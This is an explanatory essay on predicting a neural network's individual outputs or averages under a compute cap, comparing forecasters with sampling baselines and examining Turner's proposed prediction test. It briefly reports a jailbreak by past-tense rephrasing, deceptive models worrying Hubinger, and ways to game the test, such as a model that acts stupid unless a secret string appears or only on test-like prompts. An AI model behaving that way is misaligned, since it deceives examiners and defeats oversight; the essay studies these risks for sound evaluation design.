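# Predicting a neural network's individual outputs or its averages under a compute cap, and how to score the predictions

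## Two kinds of question about a network's behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this through many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer is made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which sets how much that number counts, then adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the network makes mistakes on a very large set of examples. General-purpose AI models have billions or trillions of weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

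A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The weights stay fixed during the pass, as numbers go in at the first layer and come out at the last. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, outputs a score for each category, and the highest-scoring category is the label. A language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so a long answer takes many passes.

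Someone with a network's weights and enough computing power can compute its output for any given input. But they usually cannot predict the output before running the network, or explain afterwards why the network produced it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers therefore learn how a network behaves mostly by running it on test inputs.

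A deployed model is used in far more situations than any test contains. Some of the differences look trivial, but researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Standard benchmarks can also miss serious problems. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, further training language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Tests can also miss rare failures, since a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not occur in a test of one million.

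### Testing the developer as well as the model

If tests cannot cover everything, it matters whether the developer knows how the results carry over to untested cases. One way to find out is to ask for predictions. The forecaster, which may be a person, a team or an algorithm, makes the predictions. The examiner chooses the questions, runs the network and scores the answers.

The idea goes back at least to March 2023, when Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that safety standards should examine how well developers understand their models as well as how the models behave. Hubinger was worried about a model that tries to deceive its testers. Checking such a model's behaviour means outwitting a capable adversary, whereas a developer who can explain what sort of model training produced, and why, offers a different kind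 of assurance. But it was unclear how anyone could demonstrate such understanding. One candidate Hubinger listed was "prediction-based evaluation", which judges developers by how well they predict their model's behaviour on new tasks. Hubinger did not endorse it, and doubted that success on the tasks an examiner can test would carry over to the dangerous cases that an examiner cannot.

A year later, Alan Chan (2024) set out a detailed procedure in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Chan credits Hubinger's post for the earlier discussion. The main example is an imagined licensing regime in which a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a high-risk model.

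1. The developer submits the model along with the results of an initial set of evaluations, that is, tests of what the model can do or tends to do.
2. The regulator builds a second set, the test evaluations. These involve the same category of task but can include a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer's staff go into a controlled and monitored environment where they cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
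4. The regulator gives them a detailed description of the test evaluations, and for each one they answer yes or no: will the model succeed?
5. The regulator or the developer runs the test evaluations, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does the running, someone has to make sure that it does not adjust the results to fit.

The third step matters most, because a developer who can run the test can submit the result as a forecast without understanding anything. Chan suggests two kinds of limits to prevent this. The examiner can restrict what the forecaster knows, by describing the test evaluations only in outline, describing only some of them, or sharing fewer of the initial results. The examiner can also restrict what the forecaster does, by limiting contact with the model, time or computation. The limit on computation is the compute cap, which is the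 most computation the forecaster may use after seeing the questions.

Chan warns that these limits must not be so strict that accurate prediction becomes impossible even for a model that people understand well. Every developer would then fail, and the examiner could not tell which developers understand their models. The limits must still be strict enough that a forecaster cannot pass by running the network.

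On yes-or-no questions, Chan treats accuracy near 50% as a sign of poor understanding. That threshold is sensible if the model passes about half the tests, but much too low if it passes nearly all of them. Chan's other suggestion avoids this problem by requiring the developer to do better than a control group that makes the same predictions knowing only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it.

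The direction of an error may matter too. A developer who underestimates what a model can do may release something harmful, while one who overestimates it mostly loses time. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers have a reason to exaggerate. Chan proposes grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well, or looking for forecasters who repeatedly overestimate.

Chan is not sure that this is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. It's also possible that nobody can predict evaluation results well, in which case the scores would be little help in judging any particular developer. The first objection has some merit, but it holds only if more testing eventually reaches the cases that matter. Often it doesn't, which is why predictions were wanted.

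A large OpenAI study forecast rates of bad behaviour with no cap on compute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad behaviour in those replies as their forecast of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2. On the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen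 in advance, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat a simple guess that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. They did beat that guess on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

This is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is weak evidence that the forecasters understand the network, because they got their numbers by running it many times and counting. Someone with no idea how GPT-5.4 works could have done the same. A compute cap is meant to rule out this method.

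*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach within a fixed budget, which may cover computation, memory, time or data. Without a budget, a deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero. On this view, how predictable a network is depends on the forecaster's resources.

### How much of the input and the output to specify

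With a compute cap in place, the examiner can ask for two kinds of prediction. An instance-level prediction is about one specified input, such as what the network will output or whether that output will be correct. A distributional prediction is about an aggregate over many inputs, such as the network's accuracy, its mean output or the rate of some behaviour.

Researchers have mostly worked on predicting either individual outputs or averages, not both. *PIE* (2025) describes one line of work that predicts success or failure on single items, and another that predicts numerical scores but only for whole datasets. *No Answer Needed* (2025) belongs to the first. It uses a simple classifier to predict whether a language model's answer will be right, based on the activity in one layer after the model has processed the question but before it has written any of the answer. In *Anticipatory Evaluation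 of Language Models* (2025), the forecaster is a language model. It predicts the score between 0 and 100 that another model will achieve, based on a description of the task and experimental set-up with identifying details removed.

Instance-level and distributional questions are the ends of a scale. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output on input *x*, and let *g* be a numerical feature of the output that the examiner cares about, for instance *g* = 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. A distributional question asks for the average of *g*(*f*(*x*)) when *x* comes from some distribution *D*. If *D* contains a single input, the average is the value of *g* on that input, and the question is an instance-level one. In between, the examiner can fix part of the input and let the rest vary, such as by asking about all prompts that open with a certain paragraph or all photographs taken at night.

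*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates what an overall average leaves out with six imaginary systems that steer self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. System A does worse on more winding roads, and system B does worse in thicker fog. The performance of two others depends on both conditions together, and the last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture. A question about the overall average has the same correct answer for all six. Asking about foggy roads separates B from A, and asking about individual journeys also shows how much harder the last two are to predict.

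A forecaster with a prediction for every journey can average them to get a prediction for the whole set, although making all those predictions may take a lot of computation. To predict a particular journey from the average, the forecaster needs further information.

How much an examiner asks for is separate from how much the examiner reveals. An examiner can provide every test input and ask only for a single average. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested something similar by asking language models to predict the rates of their own behaviours, varying only the information they were given. When the models had an abstract description of the evaluation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they were given their own measured record, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact questions. Even 0.24 was less than a third of the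 correlation that the noise in the measurements would have allowed, so seeing the exact inputs did not make the average easy to predict.

A question can also specify the output more or less finely. Suppose the examiner names one prompt and asks about a language model's reply. At the fine end, the forecaster has to predict the exact text, or at least the exact next token. In a coarser version, the forecaster predicts the topic of the reply, and in a still coarser one, only whether the reply is correct or whether it breaks a safety rule. For an aggregate, the forecaster might predict the share of replies in each of fifty categories in the fine version and a single error rate in the coarse version. Granularity refers to both how finely a question specifies the input and how finely it specifies the output.

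*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* favours predicting coarse outputs for most practical purposes. People use generative models partly to get text or images they could not have produced themselves, so it would be odd to demand that someone foresee every word. Users often need to know whether the result will be correct or safe. An examiner who wants evidence of understanding may have reason to ask for more detail than any user would.

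### A running example

For example, an examiner has a classifier and 10,000 test inputs. The classifier labels 90% of the inputs correctly, with 99% accuracy on 5,000 easy inputs and 81% on 5,000 hard ones. The forecaster does not know these results and has to make predictions under a compute cap of 100 forward passes, enough to run the classifier on 1% of the inputs.

The examiner could put any of these questions to the forecaster:

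| What the examiner fixes about the input | Finer output | Coarser output |
|---|---|---|
| One named input | Which label will the classifier give it? | Will the label be correct? |
| Membership of the hard half | How often will each label occur among these 5,000 inputs? | What will the accuracy be on these 5,000 inputs? |
| Only the full test set | How often will each label occur among all 10,000 inputs? | What will the overall accuracy be? |

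## Setting the compute cap and the sampling baseline

The forecaster in the example could use all 100 forward passes to run the classifier on randomly chosen test inputs, then assume that the other 9,900 inputs are like them. This method takes no understanding of the network. It works very well for some of the examiner's questions and hardly at all for others, so the examiner needs to know what score the method would get before setting the cap.

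### The error of sampling

Give each input a score of 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. If the true accuracy is *p*, a randomly chosen input scores 1 with probability *p*, and the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *k* independent scores has the same mean, *p*, but only 1/*k* of the variance. Sampling is therefore right on average, and its mean squared error is

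*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*.

The square root of this mean squared error is the standard error, which is roughly how far off a typical estimate is. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 100, the mean squared error is 0.0009 and the standard error is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every benchmark score, using the measured accuracy in place of the unknown *p*.

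The formula does not include the size of the test. If the forecaster never picks the same input twice from a set of *N*, the mean squared error is multiplied by (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1), which is 0.99 for 10,000 inputs and almost exactly 1 for a million. Making the test a hundred times longer therefore does almost nothing to stop a forecaster from estimating its average by sampling.

The formula assumes that the forecaster picks inputs independently, but test questions often come in groups, and the network tends to get a whole group right or wrong together. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A forecaster who can run the network only a few times should therefore spread those runs over many passages.

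Here is what 100 passes achieve on the questions in the running example, with one more question added:

| Question | How the forecaster spends the passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100 on random inputs | Standard error of 3 points |
| Accuracy on each half | 50 on each half | Standard error of 1.4 points on the easy half and 5.5 on the hard half |
| Accuracy on each of 100 groups of 100 inputs | 1 on each group | Standard error of about 30 points in a group with 90% accuracy |
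| Whether each label is correct | 100 on random inputs, then "correct" for all the rest | 90.1% of answers right |

The hard half is harder to estimate by sampling because *p*(1 − *p*) grows as accuracy gets closer to 50%. Splitting the passes between the halves doesn't make the overall estimate less precise, since averaging the two estimates gives a standard error of 2.9 points. But each further division leaves fewer passes per group. With 100 groups, each group gets only one pass, and a sensible forecaster would ignore the individual results and predict about 90% for every group.

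The 100 passes barely help predict whether the classifier is right on individual inputs, because they give the answer for only 1% of them. Someone who knows only that the classifier is usually right can answer "correct" every time and score 90%. The passes raise that score by a tenth of a percentage point and reveal only about ten of the thousand inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### A cap for each kind of question

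For an instance-level test with *q* questions, let *b* be the score from always giving the commoner answer. A forecaster who runs the network on *k* of the inputs and gives the commoner answer for the rest will score, on average,

*k*/*q* + (1 − *k*/*q*)*b*.

In the example, a cap of 5,000 forward passes would give a score of 95%, and a cap of 10,000 would give a perfect score. The cap has to be below one forward pass per question, and well below it if the examiner wants the score to reflect anything besides running the network.

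Language models leave more room for a cap because they generate answers one token at a time. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, so an examiner who asks whether it will be correct can allow the forecaster a pass or two per question without revealing the answer. The classifier in *No Answer Needed* works within this limit. A single-token answer leaves no such room, because one pass produces it.

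No such limit works for a question about an average. Even ten passes give the overall accuracy to within about 9.5 points, and the examiner cannot forbid sampling without forbidding all use of the network. The examiner can instead compare the forecaster with a sampling baseline, which is the result of spending the whole cap on sampling.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divide an estimator's mean squared error by the variance of a single forward pass. Sampling with *N* passes then has an error of exactly 1/*N*, so we can convert any other method's error into an equivalent number of passes. If a forecaster's predictions of the classifier's accuracy are typically off by 1 point, the normalised error is 0.0001/0.09, or 1/900. That matches the error of sampling with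 900 passes, nine times as many as a cap of 100 allows.

A single question cannot establish this, because a sampler can come close to the truth by luck. With 100 passes, a sampler's estimate of the overall accuracy will be within 1 percentage point of the truth about 38% of the time. The examiner needs to average squared errors over many questions and to know the true answers much more precisely than the forecasters do. Wu and colleagues estimated the true answers from about 17 billion random inputs, far more than any method they were testing could run within its compute cap.

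Someone who knows nothing about the network can also do better than plain sampling. On a multiple-choice test, a forecaster can read off the probability that a language model gives to the right option, which is more informative than sampling one answer. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds, so one pass gives as much precision as three passes of plain sampling. Another method, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, spaces the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the mean squared error by a factor of between 1 and 10. If the examiner uses plain sampling as the baseline, forecasters can get credit for using methods like these.

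### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in *k* independent passes is (1 − *r*)^*k*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*k*, so a forecaster who sees no cases in 100 passes can't rule out a rate of 3%. This "rule of three" is standard in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. The bound is looser for subgroups because they contain fewer passes, so a forecaster who sees no cases in 50 passes on the hard inputs can't rule out a rate of about 6% on those inputs.

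*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how high the rate of harmful outputs could be when a test that tries to provoke them finds none. The rate could still be as high as 0.57% after 520 prompts, or 0.14% after 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test the paper reviews. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of 313 prompts would find no harmful outputs 73.1% of the time.

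For very rare behaviours, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero. Guessing zero has a squared error of *r*², while sampling has a mean squared error of *r*(1 − *r*)/*k*, which is larger once *r* drops below about 1/*k*. With a rate of one in 10,000 and a cap of 100 passes, sampling has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the rate itself, while guessing zero is off by 0.01 points. The baseline for a rare behaviour should therefore be the better of sampling and a constant guess. Neither helps much with the probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

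Better sampling methods can estimate the probability of rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies prompts that may produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. It uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a different model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference by weighting each reply according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs only 5% of the samples that plain sampling would. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model. Its method generates many replies at once and repeatedly moves the sampling budget towards the partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event. A forecaster could easily beat plain sampling with either method without knowing why the model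 misbehaves.

### What a limited observer can predict

Standard information theory doesn't account for a compute cap. Claude Shannon's measure of the uncertainty left in *Y* once you know *X* assumes unlimited computation. By this measure, someone who has a classifier's weights and an input has no uncertainty about the output.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the measure depend on the observer. They begin with a set *V* of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each takes *X* and returns probabilities for the possible values of *Y*, and incurs a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the value that occurs. The entropy *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *V* can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces it:

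*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*|∅) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*),

where ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information.

In a prediction test, *X* is the network and the input, *Y* is the output, and *V* contains every predictor that runs within the cap. Raising the cap adds predictors to *V*, so the best achievable score cannot get worse. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. An observer with unlimited computation can learn as much about the sender's plans from the coded message as from the plain text, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although it adds no information by Shannon's measure.

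The theory is also relevant to whether a bad score is the forecaster's fault. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide data into a part that an observer with limited compute can learn and a part that looks random to that observer. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the one with the smallest sum of length and average penalty on the data. Its length is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and its average penalty is the "time-bounded entropy".

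Researchers trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Given only a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more compute. All three rules are equally simple to carry out one step at a time, but they differ in whether there is a shortcut for predicting the later row without working through every step.

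Some networks, or some parts of their behaviour, may be like rule 30. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographic random-number generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time, even though a short seed determines all of it. Yet anyone can predict that about half of its bits will be ones. Similarly, nobody can predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but an observer may still learn how often each kind of state occurs. So under the same compute cap, predicting individual outputs can be infeasible while predicting their average is easy. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports a related gap in quantum information theory, where a state can have almost no entropy and still be incompressible for an observer with limited computation.

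An examiner still can't know the best achievable score for a real network, because nobody can search every program that fits under a cap. Finzi and colleagues estimate their quantities by training neural networks and measuring how well they do. An examiner could similarly train the best predictor they can under the cap and use its score as a reference. If that predictor does no better than the base rate, a developer's failure to beat the base rate means little.

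### Computation before the questions arrive

A developer may have had the network for months before the cap takes effect, and can use compute in that time to prepare notes from the weights. These notes contain nothing that the weights didn't already determine, but they let a forecaster predict more under the same cap. This is desirable if the notes describe how the network works, but they might just contain the answers.

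This problem came up in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which tries to define a good explanation of a network. At first, an explanation counted as good if an algorithm could use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling in the same time. But an explanation that simply stated the average would pass. ARC therefore split the input in two. One part, the context, is chosen at random after the explanation is complete, and the algorithm has to estimate the average output given that context. ARC also limits the explanation to roughly the length of the network's weights and, in one version, limits the time spent finding it to roughly the time spent on training.

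For instance-level questions, choosing the inputs after preparation has ended is usually enough to keep the forecaster from storing the answers in advance. The exception is a network with so few possible inputs that the forecaster could run them all during preparation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 16.8 million possible inputs. A limit on the length of the forecaster's notes would rule out a full table of answers, because the table would have some 2,000 times as many entries as each network has weights (about 8,300).

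These defences do much less for questions about averages. A forecaster who ran the classifier on a million similar images last month knows its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, and collecting new images from the same source doesn't change that. Limiting the forecaster's notes doesn't help either, because the result is a single number. The examiner has to choose a class of inputs the forecaster didn't anticipate, such as photographs taken at night in the snow. ARC's random context has this effect.

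To surprise the developer, the examiner needs a large supply of classes, with enough inputs in each to measure the true answer. A developer who can guess the list can prepare for all of it by sampling. For example, 10,000 passes on each of 1,000 classes would take ten million passes and give every accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Classes picked at random are also unlikely to be the ones that worry the examiner most. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over contexts, because it considers accuracy on every context too much to demand. A forecaster could meet that standard and still be badly wrong about a few dangerous cases.

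A limit on notes is also hard to enforce and to set. An examiner can measure a file, but not what a team of engineers remembers. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, notes as long as the weights could hold an enormous number of stored results. A much tighter limit might exclude real explanations, since ARC expects a full explanation of a network could be as long as the network and as unreadable to humans.

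Neither defence works against a surrogate, a model that the forecaster trains beforehand to imitate the network using less compute. A surrogate can make predictions about inputs nobody has seen before. If running it takes 1% of the compute of a forward pass, it can answer all 10,000 questions in the example within the cap of 100 forward passes.

The examiner could count the compute for training the surrogate toward the cap, as well as the compute for running it. Finzi and colleagues use the standard approximations that training a model takes 6 operations per weight per token and running it takes 2. Suppose the network has *N* weights, and the surrogate has a hundredth as many and learns from the network's outputs. Collecting those outputs takes 2*N* operations per token, and training the surrogate on them adds only 0.06*N*. Nearly all of the compute goes to running the network, so training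 a surrogate on a million outputs would far exceed a cap of 100 passes.

But counting preparation compute would also penalize a researcher who used a million passes to work out what each part of the network does, which is the kind of study the test is meant to encourage. Counting it only for surrogates would require deciding what a surrogate is, which is hard when a good explanation may itself be a short program that someone can run in place of the network. Researchers have treated preparation differently. Xu and colleagues assume that the observer already has the best predictor in *V* and don't count the compute needed to find it. Finzi and colleagues include the program's length in their definition and, when they measure the quantity they define, count training time toward the time limit. ARC would let the search for an explanation use as much compute as training did, and regards doubling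 the total as a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The simplest option for an examiner is to have forecasters declare their preparation compute and to publish it next to the score.

### Choosing the cap

Chan warned about a test that nobody can pass, so the examiner needs a lower limit for the cap as well as an upper one.

The examiner can calculate the upper limit from the difference they want a forecaster to notice. In the example, someone who doesn't know that the hard inputs are hard might predict 90% accuracy on them, when the true figure is 81%. The standard error of sampling on that half is larger than this 9-point difference only if the forecaster has fewer than about 19 passes for it. With 50 passes, sampling would often reveal the error. With five, the standard error is nearly 18 points, and a forecaster who gets close to the true figure on many such questions probably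 knows something about the network.

The lower limit is harder to find, because it depends on what understanding makes possible. One approach is to start with a network that people already understand. Gross and colleagues did something close to this with networks that find the largest number. They compared how much computation different proofs needed to show that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Running a network on every possible input took about 2^47 operations and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 networks. Splitting the calculation into three separate pathways and checking each one exhaustively took 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3%. A proof that made fuller use of how the networks work took 2^21 operations and guaranteed 70.2%. When they left out one step of that proof, the guarantee fell to 34.9% with about the same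 amount of computation.

Understanding the network therefore makes no difference to the result under a cap of 2^47 operations, but it makes a large difference under a cap of 2^21. These results are guarantees rather than best guesses. A few hundred random runs would suggest an accuracy close to 99.9% without proving it, so an examiner who asks for predictions instead of guarantees should expect sampling to be a much stronger baseline than it was here.

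When Finzi and colleagues returned to rule 54, they saw a sharp change at one level of computation. Some of their models predicted the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. At low budgets the direct models did better, probably by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out each row overtook them with a much shorter program, most likely because they had learned the rule itself and were applying it. A cap above that budget would test whether a forecaster can run the process, and a lower cap would test whether they have found a shortcut. For a large network, nobody knows in advance whether such a point exists or where it is.

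Chan left open whether forecasters should give a separate prediction for each amount of computation, but later results suggest that they should. Wu and colleagues measured the error of their methods over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. On networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions had about a thousandth of the error of sampling with the same compute. With eight hidden layers, the settings that used the most compute did worse than sampling. A test with one cap on one network could have favored either the methods or sampling, which is a good reason to try several caps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a similar view of compact proofs, treating an explanation as good if it gives a tighter guarantee for the same computation, or the same guarantee for less.

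In the running example, the examiner might use caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 passes, at which sampling has standard errors of about 9.5, 3 and 0.9 points. Suppose that a forecaster's predictions are typically off by 2 points at all three caps. This is more accurate than sampling at the two lower caps but less accurate at the highest. Sampling would need about 225 passes to match the forecaster, whose predictions don't improve with more computation. It would also be useful to ask for a prediction at a cap of zero, where any accuracy must come from preparation or luck.

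## Asking for the exact output on a given input

In 2023 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test with a compute cap of zero. A language model's developers would have to predict its output on particular prompts, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, without running it. Turner no longer endorses the proposal, but it is still worth studying because it is close to the strictest possible test of instance-level prediction, and most objections to it also apply to milder tests.

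### Turner's test

The examiner, in Turner's version a government, supplies hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for every attempt. For each prompt, the developers predict the probabilities that the model will give to possible next tokens. Turner's example is the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally". A developer might predict that the two most likely next tokens are "unlocked", with probability 0.04, and "achieved", with probability 0.015. The developers may use other AI systems to help only if they can predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. They pass if the average error in their predicted log-probabilities stays within a fixed tolerance.

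Turner left several details open. The examiner could grade only the few most likely tokens, or give extra weight to important prompts, such as ones that try to turn the model into an agent. The tolerance could start wide and shrink over the years. Developers might also have to pass the test at regular points during training, so that nobody trains a large and dangerous model without knowing it.

The main reason for the test was that developers would probably need to understand a model well to predict it so precisely. Turner also liked that a company seeking approval would have to pay for research into how its models work, and would have a reason to build models that are easier to predict. The company couldn't get a new model approved by describing it as a small update, because its developers would still have to predict the updated model. The examiner also wouldn't need a theory about which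 dangers to look for.

Turner argued that a model could still be useful if people could work out its outputs by hand, because developers would painstakingly predict a few hundred forward passes to get permission for millions. But he doubted that anyone could do this soon. A two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights was probably out of reach without serious effort. Turner was content for the test to delay new frontier models for a long time, but he shared the worry that even developers who understood a model deeply might fail. Chan later warned about this kind of failure, which would make the test useless.

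Turner first claimed that passing the test was sufficient grounds for releasing a powerful model. In June 2023, after an exchange with Hubinger, he withdrew that claim and described the test as one tool among several. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the post altogether because he no longer believed that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text, produces models that behave well only to deceive their developers. This second change was about how dangerous the models are, so it doesn't settle whether the test measures understanding.

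### Passing without understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger had already objected to prediction tests, and he raised the objection again with Turner. Developers train language models to predict web text, so the easiest way to predict a language model may be to get good at predicting web text. Turner agreed that text statistics would help a forecaster somewhat, but expected that the forecaster would have to know something about the model itself to get below a certain error.

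In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a network with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested how well statistics of the training text predict the network's outputs. The simplest forecaster looks at up to seven preceding tokens, finds the longest run of them that occurs in the training data, and predicts the token that most often came next. On about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories, its prediction matched the network's top choice 56.7% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the nearest few tokens. Increasing the context from one token to three raised the match rate from 30.0% to 48.7%, while increasing it from five to seven added only about two points.

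Nguyen's headline figures are higher, at 79% for TinyStories and 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. To get them, Nguyen wrote hundreds of counting rules, some of which skip words or treat them as blanks, and for each token picked the rule that came closest to the network's output. A forecaster can't do this, because choosing the rule requires knowing the output. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the network rather than an explanation, which would require knowing in advance when each rule applies.

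Nguyen also reports that the network's top choice matched the next word in the story 69.6% of the time. A forecaster who could find the source of a prompt would therefore beat the counting rule by copying the next word. The examiner should write new prompts instead of taking them from published text.

A stricter tolerance works against counting rules. The examiner can run such a rule on the test prompts and set the tolerance below its error, much as they would compare a prediction of an average with the sampling baseline. It is harder to guard against a forecaster who uses a better predictor of text, which today means another language model. Hubinger pointed out that a developer could train a similar model and see what it does without adding to anyone's understanding.

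Turner replied with the rule about helpers. Developers who can't predict the original presumably can't predict a near copy either, so the rule bars them from using one. But the rule is hard to state precisely. A commenter noted that anyone with the weights can predict a single matrix multiplication and the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum. A network is mostly a long series of these two steps, so if developers may combine helpers that they can predict, they can rebuild the whole network. In the exchange with Hubinger, Turner suggested that developers should have to predict the output of any combination too. That prevents this, but it leaves them with little beyond their own reasoning and very simple programs. A compute cap is easier to enforce, and it excludes a similar model of the same size, though not a much smaller one.

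Even a near copy isn't a perfect predictor. Nguyen trained five networks that differed only in the order of their training data. They agreed closely in some contexts and much less in others, mostly contexts that are not very common in the training data. A developer who relied on a copy would therefore fail if the tolerance were tight enough. I doubt a tight tolerance would help much, since an honest developer who understood everything about the model except the chance effects of one training run would also fail.

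Developers could also tamper with the model, for example by training it to be very stupid unless the prompt begins with a secret string. The government doesn't know the string, so the developer only has to predict a stupid model. The commenter who proposed this compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and Turner found it worrying. An examiner could respond by running ordinary capability tests on the same copy of the model under the same conditions, where a crippled model would do badly. These tests would miss a model that acts stupid only on prompts that look like part of a prediction test, so the prediction test's prompts should look like ordinary use.

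A subtler trick is for the developer to reward the model during training for agreeing with a table of which token usually follows which, just enough that the table's predictions pass the test. A stricter tolerance forces the model to match the table more closely, which makes it less capable. In a way, the trick does what Turner wanted, because it makes the model more predictable, but the developer still can't tell when the model will depart from the table. The examiner can test this directly by giving more weight to prompts where the model and the table disagree.

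Turner's last reply was to ask for predictions under edits. The examiner would change the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, by switching off some components or copying in activations from a different prompt. Statistics about web text, such as a table of word counts, don't help predict the results. But Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to do so. For instance, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" while copying in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and the trained predictor had to predict whether the output would change and what it would become. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the predictors could handle new cases to some extent. A developer with enough preparation compute could therefore train a surrogate on edits too. The examiner would then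 have to use a kind of edit that the developer hadn't expected, or go back to relying on the rule about helpers.

### Small models that guess a large model's tokens

Engineers already build surrogates for language models for reasons unrelated to safety. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass instead of using a pass for each token. This speeds up the large model without changing the distribution of its outputs.

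Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the draft model gives to token *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability that the target gives it. The algorithm draws a token from *q*. If *p*(*y*) is at least as large as *q*(*y*), it accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts with probability *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*). After a rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. The chance of accepting a drafted token works out as

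Σ min(*p*(*y*), *q*(*y*)) = 1 − TV(*p*, *q*),

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)| over all tokens. Suppose the target gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fish" 10%, while the draft model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is 10% and the acceptance rate is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90%.

The acceptance rate thus directly measures how well the draft model predicts the target's probabilities, which is close to what Turner wanted to measure. It differs from the rate at which the two models would write the same word. If the draft model had exactly the target's probabilities in this example, the acceptance rate would be 100%, but words drawn independently from the two models would match only 46% of the time.

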